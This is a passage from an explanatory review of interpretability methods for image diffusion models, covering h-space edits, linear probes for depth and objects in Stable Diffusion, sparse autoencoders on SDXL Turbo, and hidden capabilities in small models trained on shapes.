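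These edits resemble those in StyleGAN's W, but h-space, the U-Net's bottleneck, doesn't determine the output by itself, because skip connections carry earlier activations around it. The bottleneck isn't always narrow. In Stable Diffusion it is an 8 by 8 grid with 1,280 channels, or 81,920 numbers at each step, five times as many as the starting noise. The method also changes the sampling rule, so its success shows that the bottleneck can control glasses under the altered rule, but doesn't necessarily show how the model draws them in ordinary sampling.

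Researchers soon repeated much of the earlier GAN work in h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) used principal component analysis to find directions, as GANSpace had done. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2023) combined the features of two images to put the content of one into the other.

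*Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025) used h-space to remove haze from photographs. To find out what the features contain, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each step to reconstruct a clean photograph from the h-space features of its noisy version. They then gave the decoders features from hazy photographs and found that the features represented different components of the hazy image depending on how much noise had been added. So an edit may act consistently across steps even though the content of h-space changes between them.

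Bodin and colleagues object that h-space methods need a modified generation process and work only in U-Nets. Many newer image generators use transformers, which lack the U-Net's bottleneck. Combining noise vectors works in either kind of model.

### Probes for depth and objects

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether Stable Diffusion represents the layout of a scene. They generated 1,000 images with 15 denoising steps each and discarded unsuitable ones, such as distorted images and flat comic art, leaving 617. One existing network marked the most prominent object in each finished image, and another estimated the depth at every pixel. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations of the self-attention layers, which combine information from all parts of the image. They trained a separate probe for each of 16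 layers at each of the 15 steps on 246 images and tested the probes on the other 371.

The table gives average results for the denoising network and for the autoencoder that turns its output into pixels. For a denoising network with random weights, it gives the best result of any probe. The Dice coefficient measures overlap with the object's outline and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Source of activations | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
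|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Random denoising network | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The probes could outline the object by the second step, when a person would see little but noise in the decoded image. The depth-estimation network failed on these partly denoised images until step 11.

If sampling is deterministic, information about the layout must be present from the start, as with the door in a GAN's church. The experiment shows that a simple linear probe can recover the layout from the network's activations long before it is visible in the image. The comparison with the random network shows that the probe's success isn't just due to the large number of activations.

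To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues kept the prompt and starting noise the same, shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline. Across about 1,850 interventions, the median overlap between the new object and the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in its original position. In the same experiment with shifted depth maps, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

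These figures are good evidence that the activations influence where the model puts things. The comparison with the original image shows only what would happen if the intervention had no effect, but an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to move the object to the chosen place. As in InterFaceGAN, though, the same networks supplied the labels and judged the results.

Changing the object representation worked during the first five steps, and changing the depth representation worked during the first three. Interventions late in the process couldn't effectively move the object, even though the probes could still read its position very accurately, so a representation that a probe can read isn't necessarily one that can be used to change the picture. Late in the process, the partly denoised image already contains the layout, and the network can probably recompute the object's position from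 it at the next step.

Probes could also help explain the abrupt boundaries in noise space. One could start the same model from two neighbouring noise vectors, one leading to a mountain and the other to a lion, and apply object probes at every step. The step at which the probes' predictions diverge would show when the model settles on a mountain or a lion. Chen and colleagues used version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion and Lobashev and colleagues used a variant of version 1.5, so their separate results can't be used to identify that step.

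In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) also used simple classifiers to read diffusion models' features. They used four datasets to study how the architecture, training images and text input affect what the features capture.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that the researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into a large set of features without labels. It approximates an activation vector h as a sum of learned feature vectors f_i, plus a constant b:

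$$h\approx b+\sum_i s_i f_i$$

Most of the coefficients s_i are zero for any particular h. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the method assumes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks use sparse combinations of directions to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions.

A feature can be any direction, so it can capture a concept spread over many units. The preference for few active features is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues showed to be necessary. The autoencoder will produce a list of features even if the model doesn't represent concepts sparsely, so the features need testing.

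Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in one to four steps. They chose four of the eleven transformer blocks through which the prompt enters the U-Net, and studied what each block adds to the activations. They ran the model for one step on 1.5 million prompts and collected a training vector from each block at every position in a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, and at most 160 of them (about 3%) could be active at any one position.

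To test a feature, Surkov and colleagues add a multiple of its vector to the block's output in a chosen region of the image. They leave the rest of the output unchanged, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't affect the picture. In models that use guidance, adding the feature to the runs with and without the prompt makes the two effects weaken each other, because guidance amplifies only the difference between the runs. They therefore add the feature to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the run without.

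They also built a benchmark for these edits. The model generates two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". Because the noise is the same, the differences in activations come from the prompt. A segmentation network marks the two animals, and the researchers transfer some of the pig's features into the run that generates the bunny. A good transfer brings the image closer to the pig prompt while changing little else. They compared this with transferring individual neurons (each block has 51,200) and with transferring the block's whole output in the marked region.

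Surkov and colleagues found that the autoencoder features allowed more fine-grained transfers than either alternative. One block was most effective for adding, removing or changing objects and details, and another for changing colour, background and style. The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, but includes only the 296 of 450 examples in which both images showed the right content and the segmentation worked. The results are therefore weak evidence about prompts that the model follows poorly.

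Surkov and colleagues trained the autoencoders on single-step generation, but the autoencoders also reconstructed activations well in the four-step process and in the original SDXL model with 20 steps. The active features changed quickly at the start and then overlapped strongly from one step to the next. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps the same meaning, but edits with these features also worked in example images from SDXL. The researchers could also edit images from FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer, after training another autoencoder on one of its layers. The method therefore doesn't need a U-Net, unlike h-space.

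A single-step model can't show when a concept appears during generation, so "Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models" examines how interpretable features change as generation proceeds. This matters for editing because timing greatly affected Chen and colleagues' interventions.

### Concepts that ordinary prompts do not elicit

Intervening on a model's internals can also reveal an ability that its normal input doesn't. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this by following small diffusion models as they trained on 32-by-32-pixel images of simple shapes. The models received vectors that specified properties such as colour and size, instead of text. The training set contained large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each kind, and the models were tested on producing small blue circles. Separate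 classifiers judged the colour and size of the results.

The models learned a property faster when it made a larger difference to the pixels. Park and colleagues varied how much red differed from blue and large from small, and counted the training steps until 80% of the test images were correct. When one property was much more prominent than the other, early in training a model that was asked for a small blue circle produced images closer to one of the training classes. If size was more prominent, for example, the circles tended to be the right size but the wrong colour. Later, the outputs shifted quite suddenly towards the correct combination.

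Park and colleagues report that, from about the time of this turn, interventions on the model's latent representations could produce the missing combination, while the ordinary input vector began to work only with further training. They call this a hidden capability. The timing matters because an intervention could in principle supply the missing concept itself. If the same interventions fail early in training and start to work at a particular point, the model must have changed in a way that made them effective.

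The main experiments use very simple images and only a few properties, although Park and colleagues used celebrity photographs to confirm some of their findings about the order of learning. They only hypothesize that larger generative models have hidden capabilities. Even so, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a failed prompt. If a model never draws a small blue circle when prompted for one, it may be unable to, or it may not yet connect the prompt to something it can already draw.
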